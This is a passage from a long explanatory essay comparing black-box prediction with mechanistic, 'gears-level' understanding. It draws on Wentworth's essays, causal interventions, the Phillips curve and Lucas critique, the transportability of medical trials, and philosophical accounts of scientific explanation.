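If someone found Wolf's die today, they could test Jaynes's explanation by measuring the die with calipers. If the explanation is right, the 1–6 and 2–5 axes should be nearly equal and the 3–4 axis noticeably different. If all three were the same length, the explanation would be wrong, however well it fitted the rolls. No measurement could contradict the bare list of frequencies, because it doesn't describe the die's shape.

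The explanation doesn't give the size of the difference. Rolls alone couldn't determine it, because the chances also depend on how a person throws the die and on the surface it lands on. When experimenters tossed a block with unequal sides, a rough or springy surface generally made it land on its largest faces more often.

Wentworth's essay states that the 3–4 axis is the shorter one, which seems to be backwards. A matchbox thrown on a table usually lands on one of its two broad faces, which lie at the ends of its shortest axis. A short 3–4 axis would therefore make 3 and 4 the most common results. They were the rarest, so the axis was probably slightly too long. Someone betting on the next roll doesn't need to know which is right, but measuring the die with calipers would quickly settle it.

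### Gears from behaviour alone

Jaynes relied on knowing how people make dice. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, seems to need no such knowledge. It considers every computer program as a possible source of the data, gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra binary digit of length, and discards any program that the data contradict. No real computer could carry this out in full, but in theory the method's forecasts become about as good as those of any method a computer could run.

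Wentworth used Solomonoff induction as his example of excellent prediction from inputs and outputs alone. But some of the programs it covers simulate gearboxes, so it may produce a model of the gears without any data from inside the box.

One reader illustrated this objection with a secret rule that picks 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 from the numbers up to 20. One program might store this list, while another might test each number for divisors. The second seems to have gears, and a search through short programs could find it without being given any arithmetic. More data would favour it further, since the list of primes up to 1,000 has 168 entries while the divisor test stays the same length. The reader argued that a visitor from a universe with different physics could similarly watch objects move here and work out that force equals mass times acceleration.

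Wentworth replied that a preference for short programs is a very general kind of prior knowledge. He agreed that it can sometimes make it possible to infer gears from behaviour, and said the core problems of building artificial general intelligence could be framed as finding black-box methods that do this.

The crank and wheel show why the word "sometimes" is needed. A program that simulates three gears and one that simulates five give the same outputs, so data on the crank and wheel cannot change the odds between them. If the two extra gears take ten more binary digits to describe, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of three gears, even if the box holds five. A program that just halves the crank's speed is shorter than either and contains no gears. Solomonoff induction would favour the gears only if simulating them were the shortest way to reproduce the data, as it might be if the data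 included photographs of the inside.

### What makes something a gear

Wentworth came to see his own definition as a black-box one, because it sorts models by the questions they can answer, not by how they are built. In 2020 he gave a second account, which he began by asking why people describe a gearbox in terms of gears rather than as a single object or a collection of atoms.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, each moving in three dimensions. Almost none of this detail matters on the far side of the box. If we average the motions of the atoms in a small patch of metal, the jiggling cancels out and leaves a good estimate of how fast the gear is rotating. That one number tells us as much about the other gears as a full list of the atoms' motions would. A gear, on this account, is a part whose influence on the rest of the system passes through a few numbers. As an equation it looks much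 like the flywheel test:

P(rest of system | summary, details of the part) = P(rest of system | summary)

For example, suppose three flats share a fuse, and each has the same kind of heater. The fuse never blows when one heater or none is on. It blows on 10% of evenings when two are on, and on 60% when all three are. The heaters can be on or off in eight arrangements, but the caretaker only needs to know how many are on to forecast whether the fuse will blow. If two are on, the chance is 10% whether they are in flats A and B, A and C, or B and C, so finding out which two won't improve the forecast. The three flats together are therefore a good gear for predicting the fuse.

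Now suppose that flat C has old wiring, and that two heaters blow the fuse on 25% of evenings if one of them is in flat C. The caretaker has to know whether one of the heaters is in flat C, as well as the total number. Which summary is adequate also depends on the question. Nobody can work out which flat is cold from the number of heaters, just as nobody can work out what sound a gear makes when struck from its speed of rotation.

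Wentworth's other examples include parts that people design to work this way. A resistor in an electronic circuit behaves the same upside down, and the rest of the circuit depends only on its resistance and the current through it. Temperature, pressure and a few concentrations are enough to describe a well-stirred liquid, but not a layer of oil on water. Before there were reliable standards, if "iron" from different suppliers could be very different stuff, a blacksmith had to know how each supplier made it, so a supplier would be a bad gear in a model of the blacksmith's trade.

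Wentworth extends the idea beyond machines in his slides in the Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. People usually think about a chunk of the world by summarising the information about it that matters far away. Wentworth presents the fact that short summaries are often enough as an empirical finding, and argues that science couldn't work as it does if they weren't. That is a fair inference from the success of science, but it doesn't tell a scientist where to draw the boundaries between the parts of an unfamiliar system.

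The second account also makes the first more definite. Someone who calls a part a gear is claiming that it has no other connection to the rest of the system. That claim can be false even if every forecast of the system's outward behaviour has been correct so far.

### Whether gears come in degrees

Wentworth holds that a model either has gears or it doesn't. He sees a large jump between treating a system as a black box and using any information about its internal structure. This conflicts with Valentine's scale, and several of Wentworth's readers disagreed with him.

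One objection is that every gear is itself a black box. Someone who can trace the motion through a set of gears may not know why metal is rigid, and every explanation eventually rests on something it takes for granted. If unexplained parts don't count against a model, it isn't obvious why treating the whole system as a black box should.

Wentworth answered with a maze example from another of his essays, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. The usual way to solve a maze is to try a path and turn back at dead ends, which works reasonably well on most mazes. But someone might notice a chain of walls that runs across the maze with a single opening, which every route from one side to the other must use. That person may know nothing else about either half. Wentworth still counts the insight as wholly gears-level, because it is a fact about how this maze works and wouldn't apply to a box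 picked at random. He accepts that people can add gears, for instance by dividing up each half of the maze.

The same reader also described a wheel with adjustable weights that rolls down a slope. One person finds by trial and error where to put the weights for a particular slope, and another finds an equation that covers a wide range of slopes. The reader thought the equation had more gears, even though the physics behind it was still a black box. But if the equation only relates the slope and the weights to the wheel's speed, it includes no claim about what happens in between. By Wentworth's first definition, it is then a black-box model with a wide range, like the scholar's rule of squares.

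Dividing something into parts doesn't always produce a gears-level understanding of it either. Statisticians split a forecasting program's error into bias, which is how far its forecasts are off on average, and variance, which is how much they change with the data it learned from. This split helps them improve the program, but another reader remarked that bias and variance don't feel like gears.

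Mixed models are the hardest to classify as either gears-level or black-box. Suppose someone forecasts whether two allies will stay together by averaging three forecasts, one from game theory, one from a theory of loyalty and one from past events. Wentworth classified such a model by its top level, so an average is a black-box model even if the models being averaged have gears. He also suggested applying the labels to each level or component instead of the whole model.

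The alternative seems better, and it removes most of the disagreement. At any one level, a model either divides the system into parts or doesn't. A whole model can do this at many levels or few, and the parts it leaves as black boxes can be large or small. These differences are enough to produce Valentine's scale. The alternative also helps address one reader's complaint that, by Wentworth's standard, nearly every model except a look-up table would have gears, so people would usually still want to know how many.

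Wentworth's jump still matters in practice, because the first division takes extra work and makes new predictions possible. Someone who divides a gearbox into two halves has to check that nothing else connects them, such as a shaft hidden behind the gears. They can then predict how one half will behave after someone hits the other with a hammer, even if nobody has ever recorded such a case.

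## What stays true when the system is changed

We can also define understanding by what a person could predict if someone changed the system. On this causal account, the scholar who found the squares in the table of falling stones understands very little, because he can't predict the figures for stones rolled down a ramp or dropped on the Moon.

### Watching a variable and setting it

To state the account exactly, we have to distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did this with structural causal models. Such a model has background variables with known probabilities, variables that the model explains, and an equation for each explained variable that determines its value from the other variables. The equations run in one direction. "Y = X" means that Y takes its value from X, so changing X changes Y, but changing Y does not change X.

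Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to 1 as do(X = 1). The intervention replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the chance that Y is 1 in the altered model. The ordinary conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), is the share of cases with Y = 1 among those where X happened to be 1.

Suppose a sealed panel has two lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. Several kinds of wiring would produce these figures. A fair coin might set X, and Y might copy X with an error one time in ten. Or the coin might set Y, and X might copy Y with the same error rate. Or both lights might follow a hidden switch, X perfectly and Y with an error one time in ten.

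Now someone connects X to a battery, so that X stays on whatever the panel does. If Y copies X, Y will be on 90% of the time. If X used to copy Y, the battery has only broken that link, and Y's coin still determines whether Y is on.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y is on when X happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that Y is on when someone turns X on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
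| Chance that X is on when someone turns Y on | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Someone who only watches the lights can't find out which column is right, because a longer record only improves the estimates of the same four percentages. They need an experiment or a further assumption. For example, if X always changes a second before Y, and causes come before their effects, then Y doesn't cause X, though there may still be a hidden switch.

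*Position* (2026), a paper on how scientists should use complex models, simulates a similar problem with Mendel's peas. Different rules of heredity can fit a record of visible traits equally well, because plants that look the same can have different ancestry. A plant grown from a round yellow pea may be pure-breeding, or it may be a hybrid with hidden factors for wrinkled and green. Crossing each with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes them. The pure-breeding plant has only round yellow offspring, while the hybrid has four kinds in about equal numbers. In the simulation, adding more crosses and recording the type of each left fewer rules that fitted the data.

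### Invariance

The battery experiment shows what X does to Y on one panel on one day. The philosopher James Woodward requires more of an explanation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argues that a successful explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, and that it must rely on invariant generalisations. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes (Woodward, 2000). Invariance is a matter of degree, and a generalisation can still explain something even if it has exceptions or holds only in one region for a limited time.

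The law of fall, for instance, gives the distance fallen in metres as 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds. It still holds for a different stone or cliff, but not on the Moon, where the factor is about 0.8. Newton's law of gravitation holds on both the Earth and the Moon, so it explains more.

Unlike the comparison with proof, interventions can show why a stone's steady gain in speed explains the distances it falls, and not the reverse. If we roll the stone down a ramp, it gains speed more slowly and the distances shrink. If we throw it downward instead of dropping it, the distances grow, but it still gains 9.8 metres per second every second.

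A standard complaint, discussed at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that accounts like this are circular. An intervention on X must not affect Y except through X. A battery that also leaked current into light Y would spoil the experiment, and we already need to know something about causes to rule that out. So the account can't explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. We can still use it to judge whether a person understands a panel or a gearbox, which is all we need here.

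### The Phillips curve

The best-known failure of invariance comes from economics. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British data, which showed that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), this "Phillips curve" seemed to let governments choose lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

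Edmund Phelps argued that the menu would change once people ordered from it. In *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time* (1967), he assumed that the curve shifts upward by one point for every point of inflation that people come to expect. Employers and workers set wages some time ahead, so they allow for the price rises they foresee. Unemployment then depends on the gap between actual and expected inflation. With made-up numbers, in per cent:

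unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for many years, while actual inflation has varied a little around that figure. A statistician who doesn't know that expectations matter will find that unemployment equals 6% minus half of inflation, and this line will fit the data perfectly. The government then uses the line to choose a policy.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Fitted line |
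|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Inflation rises unexpectedly | 2% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| People come to expect it | 6% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Government aims for 3% unemployment again | 6% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Government brings inflation back down | 6% | 2% | 7% | 5% |

The policy works at first, which makes the line look even more reliable. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. If people always expect last year's rate, holding unemployment at 3% requires inflation of 6%, 10%, 14% and 18% in successive years.

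Milton Friedman made the same argument in a speech to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. *Friedman 1968 at 50* (Cochrane, 2018) quotes a passage in which Friedman imagined a central bank that aims at 3% unemployment when the "natural" rate is higher, and concluded that the bank could succeed only by making inflation accelerate.

Friedman and Phelps agreed on the equation but, as the Royal Swedish Academy explains, disagreed about which side of it was the cause. In Friedman's account, an unexpected rise in prices leads employers to offer higher wages. Workers mistake these for a real improvement and take more jobs, so surprise inflation lowers unemployment. In Phelps's account, low unemployment makes it harder for firms to hire and keep staff, so they raise wages faster than they expect other firms to. As with the two lights, past figures on inflation and unemployment aren't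 enough to show which account is right. Price controls might help to distinguish them. If people expected 6% inflation and a law suddenly held it to 2%, Friedman's account implies that unemployment would rise, while in Phelps's account it needn't, as long as the demand for goods stayed the same.

Phelps could also explain why the old curve had looked stable. Earlier studies had probably averaged several curves, one for each expected rate of inflation, and those rates had varied only over a small range. Expected inflation was a missing variable, like the speed of Ashby's pendulum, and leaving it out caused little error while it stayed nearly constant.

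### The 1970s

American inflation began to climb in 1965 and peaked at close to 15% in March 1980, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation*. Cochrane points out that inflation rose by itself until about 1970, then rose together with unemployment, a combination known as stagflation. Levin and Taylor (2009) used surveys and market data in *Falling Behind the Curve* to show that long-run expected inflation also rose markedly from 1965 to 1969, levelled off in the mid-1970s and rose again from 1977 to 1980.

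Getting inflation down was painful, as the last row of the table suggests it would be. After the Federal Reserve tightened policy under Paul Volcker, unemployment rose to more than 10%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012), and inflation fell below 5% by the mid-1980s. Economists at first thought the curve shifted by less than the full amount of expected inflation. In *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, Hall and Sargent (2017) say that the experience of the 1970s, together with new theory, convinced economists that it shifted by the full amount.

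The decade wasn't a clean experiment, though, because oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and 1979, and more expensive oil can raise inflation and unemployment together without any change in expectations. Historians also disagree about policymakers' role. Humphrey (1986) writes that the curve began to break down as soon as policymakers tried to exploit it. But according to *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique*, the argument about expectations was already a commonplace by the late 1960s, which makes it harder to believe that governments simply mistook the curve for a stable trade-off. Either way, the equation requires only that people came to expect more inflation, for whatever reason, and the surveys suggest that they did.

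### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas generalised the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time estimated the coefficients of their equations for the economy from past data, then fed in different policies to predict their effects. This treats a policy as a do-operation, in which one equation changes and the rest stay the same. Lucas objected that the other equations change too, because their coefficients summarise decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. When the policy changes, people have reason to decide differently.

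He showed how this happens with a model of sellers in many separate markets. A seller who sees the price of his own goods rise can't tell whether they have become more valuable or all prices have gone up. Only the first is a reason to produce more, so he has to guess how much of the rise is special to his market. His best guess is the fraction

variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

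where a variance measures how much something tends to jump about. If the two variances are equal, the seller treats half of an unexpected rise as special to him. If government policy then makes the general price level three times as variable, the fraction falls to a quarter, and output responds half as strongly to the same surprise. So the government has altered the slope of the curve as well as its height.

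While policy stays steady, a statistician studying this economy will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's simplest version, adding past inflation rates to the equation doesn't improve the fit, so the statistician can't tell from the data that permanently higher inflation will have no effect on output.

Lucas found the same fault in Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's estimate of how much a tax credit for buying equipment would increase investment. They had assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent, but a firm that thinks it will soon end has an extra reason to buy now. Using their figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, Lucas calculated that if the credit was off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect they assumed. He thought that treating delays more realistically would reduce this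 somewhat, but the error would still be large.

*Gears vs Behavior* treats the Phillips curve as a model without gears, and the individual people in the theories of Friedman and Phelps as the gears it lacked. That is a fair description of the theories, but the correction didn't depend on having every gear. Phelps's 1967 paper took the link between unemployment and unexpected inflation as given, and the Royal Swedish Academy notes that he worked out how individual firms and workers might produce it only in later papers. Someone who knew only his 1967 equation would still have predicted the return to 5% unemployment, because the equation included expected inflation, the variable that the policy would change.

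### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Medicine often provides causal knowledge without a mechanism. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets a drug. This carries out do(drug = 1) on real people, because random assignment replaces the usual reasons for taking the drug, such as being very ill or having a good doctor. If the trial is large, and 60% of the treated patients recover compared with 40% of the others, then the drug works, even if nobody knows what it does in the body.

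These researchers have a black-box model by Wentworth's definition, because nothing found inside a patient could prove it wrong. They still understand something by the causal account, because they know how to change the number of recoveries. This does seem to be more than prediction, since a doctor can act on it but couldn't safely act on the mere observation that people taking the drug tend to recover. But this understanding is very limited, which becomes clear when somebody wants to use the drug elsewhere.

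Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, call an experimental result transportable if we can justifiably apply it to a different population that we can only observe. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of the people who play die during the trial, compared with 1% of those who don't. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die. The problem is to predict what percentage of New Yorkers would die if they all had to play.

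The trial alone allows several answers. If playing adds the same number of percentage points in both cities, the answer is 21.5%. If it multiplies deaths by the same factor, the answer is 87.5%. We can choose between these only by thinking about how the game kills people:

death = poor health or (playing and bad luck)

Losing the game doesn't depend on a player's health, and a revolver presumably works the same way in both cities. So we can carry over the chance that the game kills somebody who would otherwise have lived. In Los Angeles it killed 16.5 of every 99 such people, or one in six, as we would expect from a revolver with six chambers. In New York, 5% would die anyway and the game would kill a sixth of the other 95%, for a total of 20.8%. This would be wrong if New Yorkers used revolvers with five chambers, and anyone who knew the mechanism would know to check the number of chambers.

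More experiments can replace some of this knowledge. The calculation assumes that the game never saves anyone's life. Without that assumption, the Los Angeles trial shows only that the answer for New York is between 16.8% and 20.8%. Suppose a second trial, in Chicago, finds that playing raises deaths from 10% to 25%. If the game has the same chances of killing and of saving people in both cities, the results fit only a one-in-six chance of killing someone and no chance of saving anyone, so the answer for New York is 20.8% again. If deaths in Chicago had risen from 5% to 25% instead, the calculated chance of saving someone would have been −1.03, which is impossible, so the cities would have had to differ in some way that affected the game's chances of killing or saving people.

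Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 1.06% of untreated children and 0.78% of treated children died, so the vitamin prevented about 27% of deaths. Researchers suspect that it makes measles and diarrhoea rarer or milder, but they aren't sure. In West Java, 4.6% of untreated children died. Assuming the vitamin prevents the same share of deaths there and causes none, the method predicts that about 3.3% of treated children would die. The actual figure was 3.2%. Subtracting the same number of percentage points as in Aceh would have given 4.3%. The method's close match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the uncertainty around its 3.3% prediction ran from 2.5% to 4.4%.

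Even a suspected mechanism shows where the method should fail. Suppose another province also loses 4.6% of its children, but half of those deaths are drownings. The vitamin can't prevent drowning, so at best it would prevent 27% of the other deaths, and about 4% of treated children would still die. Cinelli and Pearl therefore advise caution where measles and diarrhoea aren't the main causes of death.

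### When the theory of individuals is wrong

One objection to Lucas is that a theory of individual behaviour can be wrong, in which case there is no reason to expect it to stay true when policy changes. Theories in Lucas's style, for example, usually assume that people's expectations are correct on average, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy, studies suggest that people form them partly by just looking back at past inflation. Phelps himself accepted in 1968 that there might be a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment when inflation is very low, because workers strongly resist cuts in money wages, and later researchers found support for one at inflation rates below 1–2%.

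Forecasting also doesn't seem to require such theories of why people act as they do. Lucas praised the forecasting record of the statistical models he was attacking and expected it to improve. Their users got good results partly by adjusting for recent errors. If recent forecasts had been a point too high, they subtracted a point from the next one. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had shown that formal methods of this kind, which let the coefficients drift and give recent data more weight, forecast well over short periods compared with models whose coefficients stayed fixed.

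Lucas replied that success of this kind is no evidence about a new policy. He was right, for the same reason that a perfect record of forecasting light Y from light X doesn't show what the battery will do. He also doubted that coefficients would change slowly enough for a regularly updated model to keep up. If a government announces a temporary tax, for instance, people immediately spend a larger share of what they have left, because they don't expect to be poorer for long.

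But the reply only rules out one kind of evidence. It doesn't support a theory of individuals that forecasts no better than a simple statistical model, and defenders of such a theory still have to show that it can predict the effects of a change in policy. Lucas thought no conceivable model could do this for arbitrary, unannounced policies. He hoped only to predict the effects of changes in rules that the public understands.

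Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own method is open to the Lucas critique, and proposes that economists also model policymakers' choices. A central bank changes its rules for reasons, such as high inflation or a coming election. People who can see those reasons may expect the change and act on it early, so a model that treats the change as unrelated to them will get people's behaviour wrong.

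## Explanation and mechanism in the philosophy of science

Philosophers debated whether explanation differs from prediction long before the term "gears-level understanding" existed. A leading view in the mid-twentieth century was that the two are the same kind of argument, with predictions made before the event and explanations given after it.

### Hempel's thesis

The first example in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury, whose surface sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which rises because it expands much more than glass does.

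Some of the premises here describe particular conditions, such as the glass tube and the hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The drop and the rise follow from them together:

conditions C₁, C₂, … + laws L₁, L₂, … → event E

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation of this form:

1. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
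2. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must need them.
3. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by experiment or observation.
4. The premises must be true.

None of these requirements depends on when someone does the derivation. We are explaining if we look for the premises after seeing the mercury drop, and predicting if we derive the drop from them before it happens. So an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had thought of it in time, and a prediction of this form could serve as an explanation afterwards.

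The first half of the thesis seems to conflict with ordinary explanations. We say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that such an explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the laws and most of the conditions. That seems fair in the case of the car, but it is less convincing for an example that the philosopher Michael Scriven made famous. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most of them never get it. Doctors explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, although they would have predicted that he would not develop it. Hempel answered that syphilis by itself can't then be an adequate explanation. This saves the thesis only by denying that the doctors had explained the illness, even though they had found something without which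 the patient would not have had it.

The second half is harder to defend. Suppose a flagpole is 12 metres tall, and the sun is at a height where each metre of pole casts 75 centimetres of shadow. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 9 metres long. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, because 9 divided by 0.75 is 12. Both derivations meet all four requirements, but only the first explains its conclusion. Demski's comparison of understanding with proof has the same weakness.

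Similarly, a forecaster can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because a fall in air pressure leads to both. A defender of Hempel could object that "storms follow falling barometers" has too many exceptions to be a law, but that doesn't help with the flagpole, or with an example that Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, repeats from the older debate. A man takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. This follows from the fact that no man who takes them ever does, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Hempel himself came to regard this half of the thesis as an open question.

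### Entities and activities

In all three cases, the derivation relies on something that does nothing to produce the outcome. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, therefore hold that to explain something is to describe the mechanism that produced it. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, counts their article among the most cited ever published in *Philosophy of Science*.

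The main example in "Thinking about Mechanisms" is how a nerve cell changes its voltage. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. The cell's membrane contains protein channels, each with a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part. A voltage change spreading along the membrane repels these charges, so the corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges let sodium through while keeping other substances out. Sodium flows in, and the inside of the cell rises to about 50 millivolts positive.

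Machamer and colleagues think that activities such as repelling, turning and opening explain how one stage of a mechanism leads to the next. A list of the parts and their states at each moment would leave these activities out. They point out that pneumonia clears up because of what penicillin does, not just because it is present. If a researcher can't name the activity that leads from one stage to the next, the explanation has a gap.

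Requiring explanations to cite causes deals with the counterexamples to Hempel. A flagpole causes its shadow by blocking sunlight, but the shadow has no effect on the pole. A barometer needle doesn't help cause a storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar case from brain research, where blood flow increases while a person performs a mental task, but that doesn't mean the blood flow explains how the person performs it.

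A description of a mechanism has to stop at some level of detail. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds and seldom go on to the quantum physics of bonding. Machamer and colleagues say that this level varies between fields and can change over time.

### A sketch, a possible mechanism and the actual one

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver distinguishes two ways to describe a mechanism without explaining anything. A sketch has gaps, which the author may mark with a question mark or, worse, cover with a word like "encode" or "process". A "how-possibly" model describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, but nobody knows whether they do. Only a "how-actually" model, which describes the real parts and what they actually do, counts as an adequate explanation.

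The search for how cells make proteins, which Machamer and colleagues describe, went through all of these. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik diagrammed where cells build proteins and how they supply the energy. His diagram was a sketch because no step in it put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson filled this gap with an idea adapted from the physicist George Gamow. Watson proposed that RNA, a molecule related to DNA, has holes of different shapes, that each amino acid falls into the hole it fits, and that neighbouring amino acids then join up.

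The holes Watson proposed in RNA could have put amino acids in order, but they don't exist. Researchers found that most of a cell's RNA is very similar across species, even when their DNA is very different, so holes in that RNA could hardly explain why their proteins differ so much. In the actual mechanism, a less common kind of RNA carries a copy of the order from the DNA. Small RNA molecules of another kind each bring one amino acid and pair with the copy through weak chemical bonds.

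Machamer and colleagues allow that a false mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible by showing how it might happen. This is close to Valentine's view that a model can have gears and be wrong. Watson's model had gears, which helped biologists find out that it was false, because the model implied where the holes had to be.

Craver's main case is a model that predicted extremely well. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre. One part gives the flow of sodium:

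sodium current = G × m³h × (V − V_Na)

Here G is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for sodium, and the bracket is how far the voltage is from the point where sodium would stop flowing. Both m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, then m³h is 0.1, and the membrane conducts sodium at a tenth of its maximum. Hodgkin and Huxley imagined that sodium passes only when three particles have moved into place, each with probability m, and a fourth is not blocking the way, with probability h. But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism, because very different equations would probably have predicted the pulse equally well.

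Craver concludes that the equations predicted the pulse without explaining it, and that the explanation came later, when other researchers discovered the channels. This seems a little harsh. He defends the distinction between explaining and predicting on Woodward's grounds, that explanations answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. By that standard the equations explain something, since he grants that neuroscientists can use them to predict the effects of experimental interventions. He also grants that what Hodgkin and Huxley already knew about ions and membranes was a partial explanation. But the equations don't explain why the membrane's conductance changes. Nobody could use them to work out which poisons would stop the pulse, because they don't include the channel that a poison blocks.

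Craver also uses Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees to show why hidden mechanisms are worth looking for. The chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of the seven learned to push from the end farther from the peanut, which kept it out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept using the far end. Craver concludes that they had learned a rule but not how the tube works. Their behavior with the inverted tube is weak evidence for this, though, because the old rule still got them the peanut and had no disadvantage.

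### Explanations that are hard to vary

A myth can describe entities and activities too. In the Greek story of the seasons, Persephone has to spend part of every year in the underworld, and her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves and lets nothing grow until her daughter returns. The characters act in a definite order and produce a regular result.

The physicist David Deutsch used this myth in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) to show that a good explanation must also be hard to vary, meaning that it no longer accounts for what it was meant to explain if its details are changed. The myth is easy to vary. Demeter could be angry instead of sad, or a different god could be responsible, and the myth would still account for winter coming every year. A Greek who learned that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter could have added that Demeter sends the warmth there.

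The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and gets longer days and more direct sunlight. Without the tilt, there would be almost no seasons. We can't use the tilt to explain a northern winter without also implying a southern summer.

Deutsch's criterion resembles Valentine's variation test, but Valentine keeps the model fixed and asks whether one of its variables could have had another value, whereas Deutsch keeps the facts fixed and asks whether the explanation could have been different. Someone who has only turned the crank of a closed gearbox can explain what it does with either three gears or five, so the explanation is easy to vary until someone opens the box and sees the gears.

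Deutsch doesn't provide a way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and a clever person will find more variations than a dull one. Probability can partly measure this, as when it favored the physical model of Wolf's die over a model that could fit any set of rolls. But an explanation that is hard to vary can still be false. Watson's proposal was wrong even though he couldn't easily have changed the holes in it, because each one had to fit a particular amino acid.

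### What a person can infer or do

Two people can know the same correct explanation without understanding it equally well. Newman (2013), in *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, illustrates this with the temperature of a gas. The explanation treats a gas as a crowd of tiny molecules in a box, and its main steps are:

1. A molecule of mass *m* hits a wall at speed *v* and bounces back, so its momentum changes by 2*mv*.
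2. In a box of length *L*, it returns to the same wall after 2*L*/*v* seconds. Its average push on the wall is therefore 2*mv* divided by 2*L*/*v*, or *mv*²/*L*.
3. There are *N* molecules, moving equally in all three dimensions, so only a third of *v*² counts towards any one wall. Adding up the pushes gives pressure × volume = ⅓*Nmv*².
4. Experiments show that pressure × volume is also proportional to the number of molecules times the temperature. So the temperature must be proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion, ½*mv*².

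A student could memorize these steps and recite them in order. According to Newman, this student knows the explanation but doesn't understand it. To understand it, the student has to correctly make the inferences that connect the steps, for instance by seeing that the gas exerts pressure *because* its molecules hit the wall.

The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that understanding depends on what scientists can do with a theory. He and Dennis Dieks proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who understands how a gas behaves can see at once that doubling the speed of its molecules quadruples the pressure, because each one hits the wall twice as hard and twice as often, whereas a student who has only memorised the formula would have to go back to it.

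These accounts explain why the pupil who carries the one can use a correct method without understanding it. They also treat understanding as a property of the person as well as the model, which fits the earlier finding that Valentine's tests depend on what the person using the model can derive. But a person can be skilled at using a false model. An astronomer trained in Ptolemy's system could say roughly where Mars would go next without calculating, although the planets don't move on Ptolemy's circles. De Regt is willing to call this a kind of understanding, whereas Newman would say that anyone who makes incorrect inferences has misunderstood.

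### Friedman's case for prediction

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, not by how accurately it describes the way things really work. Critics had complained that real businessmen don't do the profit-maximizing calculations that economic theory assumes they do. Friedman thought the complaint was irrelevant if firms behave as if they did.

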